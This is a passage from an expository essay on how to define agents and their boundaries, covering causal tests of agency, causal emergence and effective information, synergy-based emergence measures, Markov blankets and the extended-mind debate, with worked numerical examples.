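Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it remains when the possible goal has no further effects, but disappears when the choice has none. Their algorithm marks a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. In this example, it marks the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as a utility, and leaves the position unmarked. If there are several decisions and utilities, it assigns those linked by terminal arrows to the same agent. Researchers therefore don't have to specify in advance who is deciding or what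 they want.

The mechanism variables can also reveal influence that an ordinary diagram hides. In 2021 Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, and others proposed that a system recommending online content should be rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for real clicks. The system would then seem to gain nothing by shifting people's opinions. But developers commonly build such models from records of past clicks, so if people's opinions began to respond differently to the content, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues regard as the evidence that it is influencing them for a purpose.

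### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. Agents always choose the best available policy given what other agents do. They choose between equally good policies in a fixed order, so they don't switch arbitrarily. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single group, linked by the effects of the decisions on the utilities, and no two agents share a utility, although agents may affect one another's utilities. Finally, only the mechanisms of decisions receive terminal arrows.

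The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption, which rules out in advance anything that adapts to its consequences without being a decision. That is the kind of false positive a sceptic would worry about. The theorem therefore shows that if a system consists of ideal players in a game, experiments can reveal who the players are and what each is playing for. It doesn't prove that whatever adapts is an agent. Under weaker conditions the algorithm still finds the decisions, but it may mark other things as decisions too.

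The fourth assumption fails in some realistic cases. If a robot assistant wants exactly what its user wants, the algorithm reports one agent instead of two. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice directly affects only Bob's payoff, while Bob's choice affects both payoffs. Ann may still have a reason to choose carefully, because Bob may respond to her policy, but the algorithm can treat her choice as part of the background.

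### The thermostat and its designers

If a thermostat's heater starts cooling the room instead, the thermostat keeps reacting to the temperature by the same rule, so there is no causal arrow from how the heater affects the room to the thermostat's policy.

Including the designers requires starting the experiment earlier, by telling them what the heater will do and seeing what they build. Presumably they would build a thermostat that switches the heater on at 21 °C and off at 19 °C. The rule now depends on the effect of following it, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. This extends the system back in time as well as outwards in space, because the adaptation happened before the thermostat was installed.

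Designers can still affect the result when the diagram leaves them out, as Kenton and colleagues show with a thermometer. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the algorithm marks the blueprint as the decision. If the diagram omits the blueprint, the algorithm marks the thermometer, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. The result for a device therefore depends on whether the experimenter changes the world before or after the device is made.

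The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Suppose a program trains in a version of the mouse's world where the cheese is always on the left, and learns to always go left. Its developers then freeze its policy, so it stops learning. If the cheese moves to the right, the program still goes left, but training it again would produce a policy that goes right. Kenton and colleagues accept that, on this view, the training process is an agent but the policy it produced generally is not. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

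A reader commenting on a forum summary by Kenton and colleagues asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Kenton and colleagues replied that a reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. They hoped to distinguish these cases from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

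This answer is consistent, but it implies that natural selection is an agent and that every organ and tool arguably inherits some agency. To say anything useful about a particular organ or tool, we then need to know how much of the adapting it does itself, and the original definition provides no way to measure that.

### Learning, speed and the edge of a policy

The mechanised graph does not represent learning. It records which policy the mouse adopts for each kind of floor, but not the trials in which the mouse discovers that the floor has changed, or how many trials it needs. The proof also assumes that agents respond perfectly to every change.

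*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt helped to supervise, represents the learning explicitly. One example is a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. After each round, it updates its policy using the old policy, the machine it chose and the payout. If the policy eventually settles, one can leave out the rounds and keep only how the final policy depends on how the machines pay. The result is a mechanised graph like the mouse's, except that the learning process explains the backward arrow. Settling is not enough for agency, however, because an update rule might settle without optimising anything.

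Ånestrand also argues that the speed of change is crucial. A person's policy has to change for them to count as adapting, but if it changes completely from one moment to the next, they aren't consistently pursuing anything. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring speed by making interventions that last for different lengths of time. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They also suggest measuring how well a system performs after it adapts, and how many kinds of change it can adapt to. These measures would make agency a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question, and would put the reflex and the person at different points on a scale.

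The line between a policy and its inputs is harder to draw. If a program can see the cheese and always moves towards it, its behaviour changes when the cheese moves but its rule doesn't, so by this definition it hasn't adapted. The distinction matters when the ice changes. If the program slips three times out of four, it gets the cheese only a quarter of the time, whereas a learner that aimed away from the cheese would get it three quarters of the time.

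Suppose the program remembers its slips and starts to aim the other way after enough of them. If its memory is part of its policy, the policy has changed, but if its memory is an input, the program has been following one rule all along ("if you usually slip, aim the other way") and nothing has adapted. Ånestrand raises the same puzzle about people, whose memories change constantly while their ways of using them may change very slowly. The puzzle also arises for trained language models, which can respond to new information in a conversation although their weights are frozen.

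*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm's answer depends on how someone draws the diagram. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only if the diagram includes the mechanism variables, although the versions with and without them are essentially the same causal model. The paper also criticises the assumption that some variables represent utilities. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness, based on predictive accuracy, that doesn't need mechanism variables.

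Kenton and colleagues reply that repetition is a natural way to draw the line. In a repeated game, the choice and the reward occur afresh in every round, while the policy and the rules of the game carry over between rounds. This works well for a mouse in a series of trials but less well for people, who can change their whole approach after a single event, as another comment on the forum summary pointed out. Ånestrand concedes that the line isn't always clear, and that moving it can change the number of agents in a system with two learners. Both learners may settle on a policy in one description, while in another only one does and the other learner is better treated as part of its environment.

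One reader of the summary concluded that the definition mainly shows how hard agents are to identify. The authors largely agreed that nobody can yet run a procedure that lists all the agents in an environment. They valued the experiments mainly because someone could perform them in principle, which gives the word "agent" a definite meaning. That is a reasonable defence of the definition as philosophy, but someone with an unfamiliar system must still choose the variables and decide how long to wait for the system to adapt.

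### Is causal responsiveness enough?

Changing a mechanism is difficult, but a simpler experiment might be enough: changing something on one side of a system's boundary and seeing whether anything happens on the other. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, tried this on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, where a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours.

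The experiment used a ring of 210 cells. Ten cells, following one rule, were the agent, and the other 200, following another rule, were its environment. After 64 updates, one cell was flipped in a copy of the ring, and both versions ran for 32 more updates. Because the rules are deterministic, the mutual information between a random flip and any later cell is one bit if that cell differs between the two versions and zero if it doesn't.

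From many such flips LuValle and colleagues calculated three averages, each between 0 and 1. X measures how widely flips inside the agent region spread outwards, Y how widely flips in the nearby environment spread inwards, and S how much of an internal flip persists inside while the environment is held to its original course. They combined these into a coupling score,

C = S(X + Y).

Of 2,000 random pairs of rules, 1,625 had a positive score and the rest scored zero. The median was about 0.004, out of a possible 2. When every cell in the ring followed rule 90, under which a cell turns on if exactly one of its neighbours was on, the score was 0.123, about thirty times the median. Rule 90 has no task to perform and nothing to adapt. A positive score requires only that some influence cross the boundary, in one direction or both, and that part of the effect of an internal flip persist. About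 four in five random pairs met these conditions, so a positive score is very weak evidence of agency.

A low score is not strong evidence against agency either. A mechanism that detects and repairs errors well may score low because it erases a flipped bit at once. Some effects also appear only when several cells change together. The researchers imposed the boundary themselves. For one pair of rules, widening the agent region from six cells to twenty reversed the main direction of influence, though it also changed how many cells followed each rule.

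LuValle and colleagues do prove that a certain kind of success requires causal information. Imagine a controller that faces a random challenge, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and must respond with the same number. The challenge affects a sensor, the sensor affects an action, and the action produces the response. If any link in this chain carried no information, the response would be right only half the time. More precisely, if the controller makes errors with probability ε, which is less than 1/2, then each link must carry at least

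1 − H(ε) bits,

where H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A controller that is right nine times in ten therefore needs at least 0.53 bits at every link.

The proof holds only if the challenge is unpredictable, no single response suits every challenge, and the challenge has no other route to the response. Thick insulation can keep a room warm without carrying any information about the weather, because the same response works every day. The theorem concerns whole channels in a specified task, so it doesn't make the automaton scores a minimum requirement for agency.

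Even in this simple task, transmitting information isn't sufficient for success. LuValle and colleagues compared a controller that tries to match the challenge with an otherwise identical one that reverses every action. With error rates of 10, 5 and 10 per cent at the three links, both controllers transmit 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits, but the matching controller succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time and the reversing one 21.2 per cent. Likewise, a thermostat with its wires crossed would transmit as much information about the temperature as a working one.

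The reversing controller arguably counts as a failure only because of the task the experimenters chose. If its goal were to give the opposite number, it would succeed 78.8 per cent of the time. The measurements fit these two opposite goals equally well, which makes them even less useful for identifying goals. Under the definition of Kenton and colleagues, neither controller would count as an agent by itself, whatever its goal, because each follows a fixed rule.

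If the effect of the controllers' actions were reversed, the matching controller's success rate would fall to 21.2 per cent and stay there. An adaptive controller would start reversing its actions, and its success rate would return to 78.8 per cent. Each link would carry exactly as much information after this recovery as before the change, so measuring only the amounts of information would not reveal that the controller had adapted.

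## The view that a system should be described at its most causally informative scale

Every experiment described so far began with variables already chosen. The triangle occupied one cell of a maze and the mouse occupied one of three squares, and no experiment described either at the scale of molecules. In 2013 Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed choosing the variables that describe a system at the scale where its present state has the most causal influence on its next state, measured in bits.

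Hoel and his co-authors showed that a less detailed description of a system can be more causally informative than the most detailed one, even though the most detailed one contains everything the others contain. They called such cases causal emergence. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the example of a gas. Physicists can describe the collisions of its molecules only with probabilities, whereas its pressure and temperature obey short, exact equations.

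### Effective information

The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and notes which state follows. Effective information is the mutual information between the state that was set, c, and the state that follows, e:

EI = (1/n) Σ p(e|c) log₂ (p(e|c) / p(e)).

The sum runs over every pair of c and e. Here p(e|c) is an entry in the table, and p(e) is the average of the column for e, which is how often e follows when all starting states are equally likely.

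Two things can keep effective information low. The same cause may have different effects on different occasions, which is noise, or different causes may have the same effect, so that the effect reveals little about which cause produced it. Hoel measures these separately. If C is the state that was set and E the one that follows, then

determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n,

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n.

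Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state can lead to any state with equal probability. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if all successors turn up equally often. Together they give

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

The last factor increases with the number of states in the description. A light switch that perfectly controls a bulb has an effective information of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings that perfectly controls a bulb with 256 brightness levels has 8 bits.

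The heater with a low and a high flame has both defects, since "off" can lead to either flame and both flames lead to "off". Its determinism is 0.79, its degeneracy is 0.21, and its effective information is 0.92 bits. Grouping the two flames as "on" removes both defects and raises effective information to 1 bit. Grouping "off" with "low" instead reduces it to 0.14 bits, so a coarser description is not always more informative.

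### Four states in full

An even simpler system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads back to itself.

If an experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also follows a quarter of the time, so H(E) is 2 bits. Once the experimenter has set the system to 4, there is no uncertainty about what comes next. After any of the other three there are log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore 0.75 × log₂ 3, and

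EI = 2 − 0.75 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. Since the two are treated as equally likely causes, effective information is exactly 1 bit. That is about 0.19 bits more than for the four-state description, even though the coarse description no longer distinguishes between states 1, 2 and 3.

The same calculation for some of the other groupings shows where the gain comes from.

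| Grouping | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ n | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.41 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.61 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 4}, {2}, {3} | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.07 |

Over the first three rows, the number of states falls, which by itself would lower the score, but determinism rises enough to outweigh the loss. The last grouping combines a state that never moves with one that moves at random, and loses almost all the information.

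The difference can be much larger. In a system that moves at random among 999 states and never enters or leaves a thousandth, the microscale has only about 0.01 bits. Grouping the 999 into one state still gives 1 bit.

Causal emergence can occur without noise. Hoel and his co-authors also studied a deterministic network of six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs were on a moment before. The network has 64 states, but many share a successor because an AND gate turns off for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Its degeneracy is 0.59, and its effective information is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. The best grouping has eight states, each with a different successor, and its effective information is 3 bits.

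If every microstate had exactly one successor and no two shared one, the microscale would already have the highest possible score, and no grouping could improve on it. Fundamental physics may be like this. Hoel considers it an open question and adds that, even if it is, his method would help scientists choose a scale when they cannot observe or control the lowest one. This reply weakens his position considerably, because the chosen scale would then be best only for investigators with limited access to the system.

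### The comparison with a noisy telephone line

The reductionist's default view, as *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2022) describes it, gives a more general reason to doubt the gain. On this view, a high-level description only compresses a low-level one. Compression can preserve or lose information but never add any, so it seems the extra 0.19 bits can't come from the grouping.

Hoel answers with a result from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel, such as a bad telephone line, turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, just as a transition table turns present states into next states. How much information gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is the largest amount that any choice of frequencies can achieve:

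capacity = max I(X;Y), over all probability distributions for the input X.

Suppose someone uses the four-state system to send twelve random bits. If each state stands for a different pair of bits, the message takes six transitions, but the receiver can't tell which of states 1, 2 and 3 the sender chose, so only about 4.9 of the twelve bits get through. If the sender instead uses just two signals, "any of states 1 to 3" and "state 4", the message takes twelve transitions and arrives without error. Each transition then carries 1 bit, the capacity of this channel, instead of 0.81.

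On this account, a macroscale works like an error-correcting code because it uses fewer distinct signals but more reliable ones. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the maximum effective information that any permitted description of it can achieve. Causal capacity can't exceed the channel capacity, but it gets closer to it as the modeller gets more freedom, for example to leave some components out of the model or hold them fixed.

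The comparison also shows how a compressed description can score higher. An experimenter who sets the four microstates equally often chooses state 4 a quarter of the time, while one who sets the two macrostates equally often chooses it half the time and each of the other states a sixth of the time. If the experimenter kept the original frequencies and only recorded the results in two groups, the score in this example would still be 0.81 bits, so the whole gain comes from intervening with different frequencies. Critics have therefore objected to the assumption that all the states of a description should be equally likely.

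### Genes in hearts and yeast

In *Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems*, Hoel and Levin (2020) applied the measure to part of a gene network that controls early heart development in mice. The model has five components, each on or off, so it has 32 possible states. A search for better groupings reduced these to 18 and raised effective information from 2.78 to 2.9 bits. The model is deterministic, so the whole improvement came from removing degeneracy.

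The gain is small, but the search put some of the states into two informative groups. Both groups require an external signal called Wnt to be active, and they differ only in whether the gene *Foxc1_2* is on or off. Hoel and Levin conclude that once the signal is present, this gene alone determines which path the network takes, so a biologist who wanted to change the path would know where to intervene. Looking only at where the network ends up would not reveal this, because 31 of the 32 states eventually lead to the same final state.

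In a larger network from baker's yeast, grouping reduced 1,764 states to 596. Hoel and Levin note that randomly grown networks show almost no causal emergence, so a network's size alone does not produce it. They suggest that living things benefit from reliable high-level states because molecules are noisy and because mutations can then change the details without changing the result. The review *Emergence* (2025) reports that multicellular organisms generally show more causal emergence than single-celled ones.

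These results can overstate causal emergence when the data are poor, because errors in measuring a gene network look like noise in the network itself, and grouping removes both. This is a particular problem in biology, where maps of gene networks are often incomplete.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025) revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* and identified two faults in the original version. The original version relied on effective information, which assumes that all states are equally likely, and it selected a single best scale even for systems, such as computers, that seem to work at several.

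The published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), starts from two older ideas about causes. A cause is sufficient for an effect to the extent that the effect follows whenever the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't occur without it:

sufficiency = p(e|c),

necessity = 1 − p(e|not c).

A signal to a neuron may be sufficient to make it fire but not to produce one exact exchange of ions, because the ions move partly at random. A higher-level cause can also be necessary when a lower-level one isn't. For a thermostat to read 20 °C, the room must be at that temperature, but the air molecules don't have to be in one exact arrangement, because countless others would produce the same reading.

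In the four-state system, state 1 is sufficient for state 2 only to degree 1/3, and necessary for it to degree 7/9, since states 2 and 3 can also lead there. Between the two macrostates, each cause is completely sufficient and necessary for its effect. Determinism and degeneracy express the same ideas in terms of information, and Hoel now scores a scale by

CP = determinism − degeneracy,

where CP stands for "causal primitives". This is effective information without the factor log₂ n, so a description no longer earns credit for having many states.

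Dropping that factor reveals cases the old measure missed. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads with equal probability to any state in its own block. Effective information is 1 bit at both scales, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory. But CP rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the blocks. Hoel then increased each state's probability of staying the same in 50 steps. The gain in CP from grouping shrank steadily and vanished once every state was perfectly predictable, as it should with a sensible measure.

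The new theory also measures how the score changes along a path from the finest description to a coarser one. In the four-state example, CP is 0.41 for the separate states. It rises by 0.17 when states 1 and 2 are grouped, and by another 0.42 when state 3 is added to the group. The theory credits each scale with the increase it brings and the microscale with its initial 0.41, whereas the original theory credited only the macroscale.

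Hoel uses the entropy of the gains to measure how evenly they are spread across scales, and he calls this measure emergent complexity. He compared two eight-state systems, both of which end in two groups of four states. In the first, all the states within a group behave alike, and the last step brings most of the gain, so the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest, and the gains are spread over intermediate scales. Its emergent complexity is 2.56 bits, very close to the maximum of 2.58 for a path of six steps.

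Hoel argues that the new theory no longer depends on treating all states as equally likely, because CP can rise even when the experimenter weights states by how often they actually occur. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), which he co-wrote, supports a broader version of this point by finding causal emergence under more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields. Effective information was the most conservative of the measures examined.

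CP can rise even when the information stays the same. Grouping the four states without changing how often the experimenter sets each one leaves the information at 0.81 bits, but CP doubles from 0.41 to 0.81 because that information is now a share of one possible bit instead of two. CP therefore measures how fully a description uses the distinctions it makes, and a description that makes fewer distinctions can use them more fully. Using distinctions fully is a reasonable thing to want from a causal model, and bad groupings still score badly. But saying that the higher level uses its distinctions more fully is a weaker claim than saying that it contains causal influence missing from the lower one.

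### Spreading causation over every grouping

Following a single path leaves out most of the possible descriptions, since even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extended the theory to all possible groupings. They compare each grouping with every finer grouping that can be merged into it, and credit it with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among those finer groupings.

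The four-state system has fifteen possible groupings, and only five get any credit. Leaving the states ungrouped gets 0.41, each of the three ways of pairing two of the random states gets 0.17, and grouping all three random states gets 0.42. These credits add up to more than 1, even though no single scale can score above 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the credits don't generally sum to the maximum, so they can't be read as shares of a fixed total.

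The method gives sensible results in a slightly larger example, where one state feeds into a cycle of two states, which leads to two final states. Only five of the 52 possible groupings of these states contribute. The largest contribution comes from the grouping an engineer would probably choose, which divides the states into source, cycle and end.

Systems differ greatly in which scales the contributions come from. Jansma and Hoel call a system top-heavy if the contributions come mostly from very coarse descriptions and bottom-heavy if they come mostly from fine ones. They grew networks of 40 states in which new states were more likely to connect to states that already had many connections, and varied the strength of this preference. Weak preference produced bottom-heavy systems, and strong preference produced top-heavy ones. The contributions were most varied and widely spread near the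 strength that produces scale-free networks, in which a few states have very many connections and most have few.

A system can be designed so that only one macroscale contributes. Its states form cycles, and the system usually moves from one state to the next but sometimes stays where it is. Grouping all the states in a cycle makes the system's behaviour more predictable, because it never leaves that cycle, while grouping only some of them does not. One such system has 877 possible groupings and a single emergent scale.

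All this assumes the investigator already knows the complete transition table. The examples are small and artificial, and the number of groupings grows so fast that larger systems require shortcuts. *Engineering Emergence* shows what a system with one or many causal scales would look like, but does not establish which kind a brain is.

### Whether the whole predicts what the parts do not

Another approach compares a whole with its parts instead of comparing fine descriptions with coarse ones. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) call a feature of a system causally emergent if it predicts something about the future that no part predicts separately.

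In their simplest example, three lamps are randomly reset every second, except that nine times in ten the number of lit lamps stays odd if it was odd, or even if it was even. Knowing the state of one or two lamps doesn't help predict any lamp, but knowing whether the total is odd or even gives 0.53 bits of information about whether the next total will be odd or even. By Hoel's original measure, there is no emergence here, because effective information is 0.53 bits both for the eight detailed states and for the two groups, odd and even. The two approaches therefore disagree about what emergence is, as well as how to calculate it.

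Rosas and colleagues base their theory on partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several sources give about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from several together. A system can have emergent features only if its parts carry synergistic information about the future. Calculating this exactly is very hard for large systems, so they also offer a simpler test. If V is the proposed feature and X₁, X₂ and so on are the parts, then

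Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xⱼ now; V later).

A positive Ψ is enough to show that the feature is emergent. A negative one settles nothing.

They tested this on the Game of Life, using a grid of 225 cells. Each run began with two self-sustaining patterns, like the glider, facing each other. The feature was the set of pattern types present, and after 1,000 steps Ψ was 0.58. The types present at the start predicted the types at the end well but gave almost no information about any individual cell.

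They also used recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain as it reached for things. The proposed feature was a computer model's prediction of the monkey's wrist position from all the electrodes. Ψ was 1.275 over an interval of 8 milliseconds and stayed positive for intervals up to about a fifth of a second. Scrambling the timing of the wrist data before training the model lowered Ψ substantially, which suggests that the result isn't just caused by brain signals changing slowly.

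The test has a serious weakness in large groups. If ten fish all carry the same bit of information about where their school is heading, Ψ subtracts that bit ten times. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction that adds back the repeated information. For six schools of ten fish, with the centre of the school as the feature, the correction raised the average score from −0.01 to 0.98.

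The correction can also change which system looks most emergent. In simulated flocks, the original score was highest when the birds balanced staying together against avoiding one another. After the full correction, the score was highest for birds that didn't avoid one another and circled in a rigid formation. Sas and colleagues say this needs further study before anyone draws a firm conclusion. Until then, it is more reliable to use a positive score as evidence that a flock has some collective feature than to compare two scores to judge which flock has more of it.

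This approach works with recorded data, whereas Hoel's requires a full transition table. But when the data come from observation alone, "causal" means only "predictive", and an unrecorded common cause could make the test give a wrong result, just as hot weather makes sales of swimwear and air conditioners rise together. Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's interventions may include transitions a system never makes in practice. Hoel replies that a measure based on a system's actual behaviour changes with how varied that behaviour is, even if the causal connections stay the same.

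Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, combine the two approaches. They set all the parts at random and independently, as Hoel would, and then ask what the parts reveal separately and together. Independent parts share no information about one another, and Yang and colleagues prove that the redundant component then disappears. What remains is

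synergy = EI(all parts → target) − Σ EI(each part → target),

which can't be negative. For the three lamps, all 0.53 bits are synergy. Grouping the states by whether the total is odd or even turns this joint influence of three variables into the influence of one variable on itself, which is much easier to describe. The price is that the investigator must again know how the system responds to interventions, or have a trained model that predicts it.

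### A scale is neither a boundary nor a goal

The four-state system has a best scale, but it is not a mind. It has no inputs and does nothing that one could explain by a belief or desire. A high score for causal emergence is therefore not evidence of agency by itself. Hoel's remark that his theory makes an agent description "really real" needs a further step, because the theory can show that a high-level description is causally informative without showing that it describes an agent.

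Choosing a scale also does not settle where a system ends. The group {1, 2, 3} contains three states of the whole system, not three of its parts. Likewise, describing a heater as "on" or "off" does not determine whether the heater is part of the thermostat or part of its surroundings.

Like the amounts of information that LuValle and colleagues measured, effective information does not depend on goals. If the group {1, 2, 3} always led to state 4, and state 4 always led back to the group, the coarse description would still score exactly 1 bit.

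The measure can still supply the variables for a test of agency. An investigator studying an unfamiliar machine could first look for groupings with high scores, then use them as the variables in Kenton and colleagues' procedure.

This would require more than one transition table, because each table describes a system with fixed rules and the procedure tests for changes in the rules. The investigator would need a new table after each intervention on a mechanism, and the best grouping might differ between tables.

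A grouping could also hide what an agent controls. Treating low and high flames as "on" improved the description of the heater because both were always followed by "off". But if a thermostat learned to use the low flame in mild weather and the high flame in cold weather, an investigator who recorded only "on" and "off" would see no change. Adding the room's temperature to the table could reveal the change, because the two flames would then have different effects, which would be a reason to keep them separate.

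## The view that an agent ends at a statistical boundary

The food, waste and signals that a living cell exchanges with its surroundings all pass through its membrane. Ideally, someone who knew the exact state of the membrane would learn nothing more about the inside of the cell by studying the fluid around it. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) uses the membrane as an intuitive example of a Markov blanket. Some researchers propose that agents end at boundaries of this kind. This would determine what belongs to the system, a question that choosing a scale leaves open.

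The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for networks of variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied it to living things, and in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) he divides the world into four groups of variables. External variables affect sensory ones, which affect internal ones. Internal variables affect active ones, which affect external ones. The sensory and active variables together form the blanket, and the internal and external variables can influence each other only through it.

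For a thermostat, the temperature of the room is external and the sensor's reading is sensory. The device's record of whether the room last reached 19 °C or 21 °C is internal, and the signal it sends to the heater is active. The blanket condition is

I(internal; external | sensory, active) = 0.

The quantity on the left is a conditional mutual information. It is the number of bits one can still learn about the inside from the outside when the blanket's state is already known.

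### A crack in the thermostat's case

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the heater is disconnected and the room is equally likely to be cold or warm. The sensor reads the room correctly nine times in ten, and an internal switch matches the sensor nine times in ten.

The switch then matches the room 82 per cent of the time, so the two share about 0.32 bits. Someone who already knows the sensor's reading can't predict the switch any better by also checking the room. The conditional mutual information between the switch and the room, given the sensor, is therefore zero, which makes the sensor a perfect blanket. The blanket doesn't isolate the switch from the room, because all 0.32 bits still reach the switch through the sensor.

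Now suppose the case has a crack, and one time in ten the air acts on the switch directly, so that the switch matches the room instead of following the sensor. When the sensor reads "cold", the switch is in its cold position 91 per cent of the time if the room is cold, and 81 per cent of the time if it isn't. Checking the room therefore slightly lowers the remaining uncertainty about the switch, from 0.469 to 0.463 bits, a leak of 0.006 bits.

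| How often the air acts directly on the switch | Leak, in bits |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.006 |
| 1 time in 4 | 0.03 |
| 1 time in 2 | 0.11 |
| Always | 0.47 |

A practical test accepts any leak up to some tolerance ε. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the first two thermostats in the table have a boundary at the sensor, and with 0.05 bits the first three do. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one tolerance over the other. In every row, the switch matches the sensor exactly nine times in ten, so an investigator who compared only the switch and the sensor would never notice the crack.

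Simplified measurements can make a boundary look tighter than it is. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) applies this measure to simulated chemical spots that copy themselves. It notes that the leak between simple summaries of the inside and outside can be smaller than the leak between fuller descriptions, but not larger, as long as the description of the blanket stays the same.

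### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, whose memory is failing. He writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it the way other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes what the notebook contains even when he isn't reading it, because the entries guide his behaviour just as stored memories would, and that the notebook is therefore part of his mind.

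The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has used Markov blankets to argue against this. He thinks the mind begins where the receptors deliver sensory input and ends where the brain's predictions about movement arrive, mainly in the spinal cord. Everything beyond those boundaries, including the notebook, is a hidden cause that the brain must infer from its evidence.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, accept that a blanket marks the limit of a mind but deny that it has to be the one around the brain. Blankets occur at many scales, from large molecules to organs and whole people, so finding one around the brain doesn't show that the mind stops there. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein choose among the candidates using Friston's free energy principle, which describes anything that persists as keeping its prediction errors low over the long run. They argue that it is the whole embodied agent,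 sometimes together with things it has made, that keeps these errors low.

Their first example is a spider, which catches its food with a web it builds and maintains. The web extends the spider's sensory surface, so one can draw the blanket around both spider and web. Otto likewise maintains his notebook, and without it his expectations would often be wrong. They conclude that the boundary of a mind is negotiable and can include objects in the environment. Boundaries can also be nested. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, in *The markov blankets of life*, consider how multiple blanketed systems can form a larger one with its own blanket.

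Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, defends the notebook against more specific objections. Hohwy doubted that a notebook plays any part in minimising prediction error. Clark replies that a part can be inert and still help the whole survive, like the stones some birds swallow to grind their food. Hohwy also disliked the idea that the notebook is both part of Otto's mind and something that mind represents, since this seems to produce two overlapping agents. Clark compares the notebook to a pair of spectacles, which help determine what evidence reaches the brain while someone wears them, but become one more object to look for when lost.

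These replies make the extended mind more plausible, but they depend little on the blanket. A blanket around Otto's nervous system and another around Otto and his notebook can both satisfy the condition at the same time. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein prefer the wider one because of an additional premise about what keeps Otto's errors low in the long run.

Clark more or less concedes this. He describes an experiment in which Botox stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences. He thinks that talking about blankets doesn't help us decide whether the facial expression is part of understanding the sentence or only an input to it. In his view, which layer of blankets to emphasise depends on what one wants to explain.

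Facchin, who believes that minds can extend, goes further in *Extended predictive minds* and argues that Markov blankets should drop out of the debate. To pick the blanket that bounds the mind, one must already have a view about what belongs to the mind, so using blankets to settle that question is circular. And if the mind is defined as whatever lies inside the right blanket, then trivially nothing outside the blanket is part of it. Otto's notebook would then be "internal" if it counted as part of the mind at all, but the debate is about whether things outside the body can be part of the mind.

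### Individuals that carry information forward

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) start from persistence instead of separation. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its own past into its future. They want a method for finding individuals on another planet without knowing what kind of life to expect, and so without looking for membranes or genes.

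Let S be the present state of the candidate system, S′ its next state, and E the present state of its environment. The paper defines three quantities:

organismal individuality: A* = I(S′;S),

colonial individuality: A = I(S′;S|E),

environmental determination: nC = I(S′;E|S).

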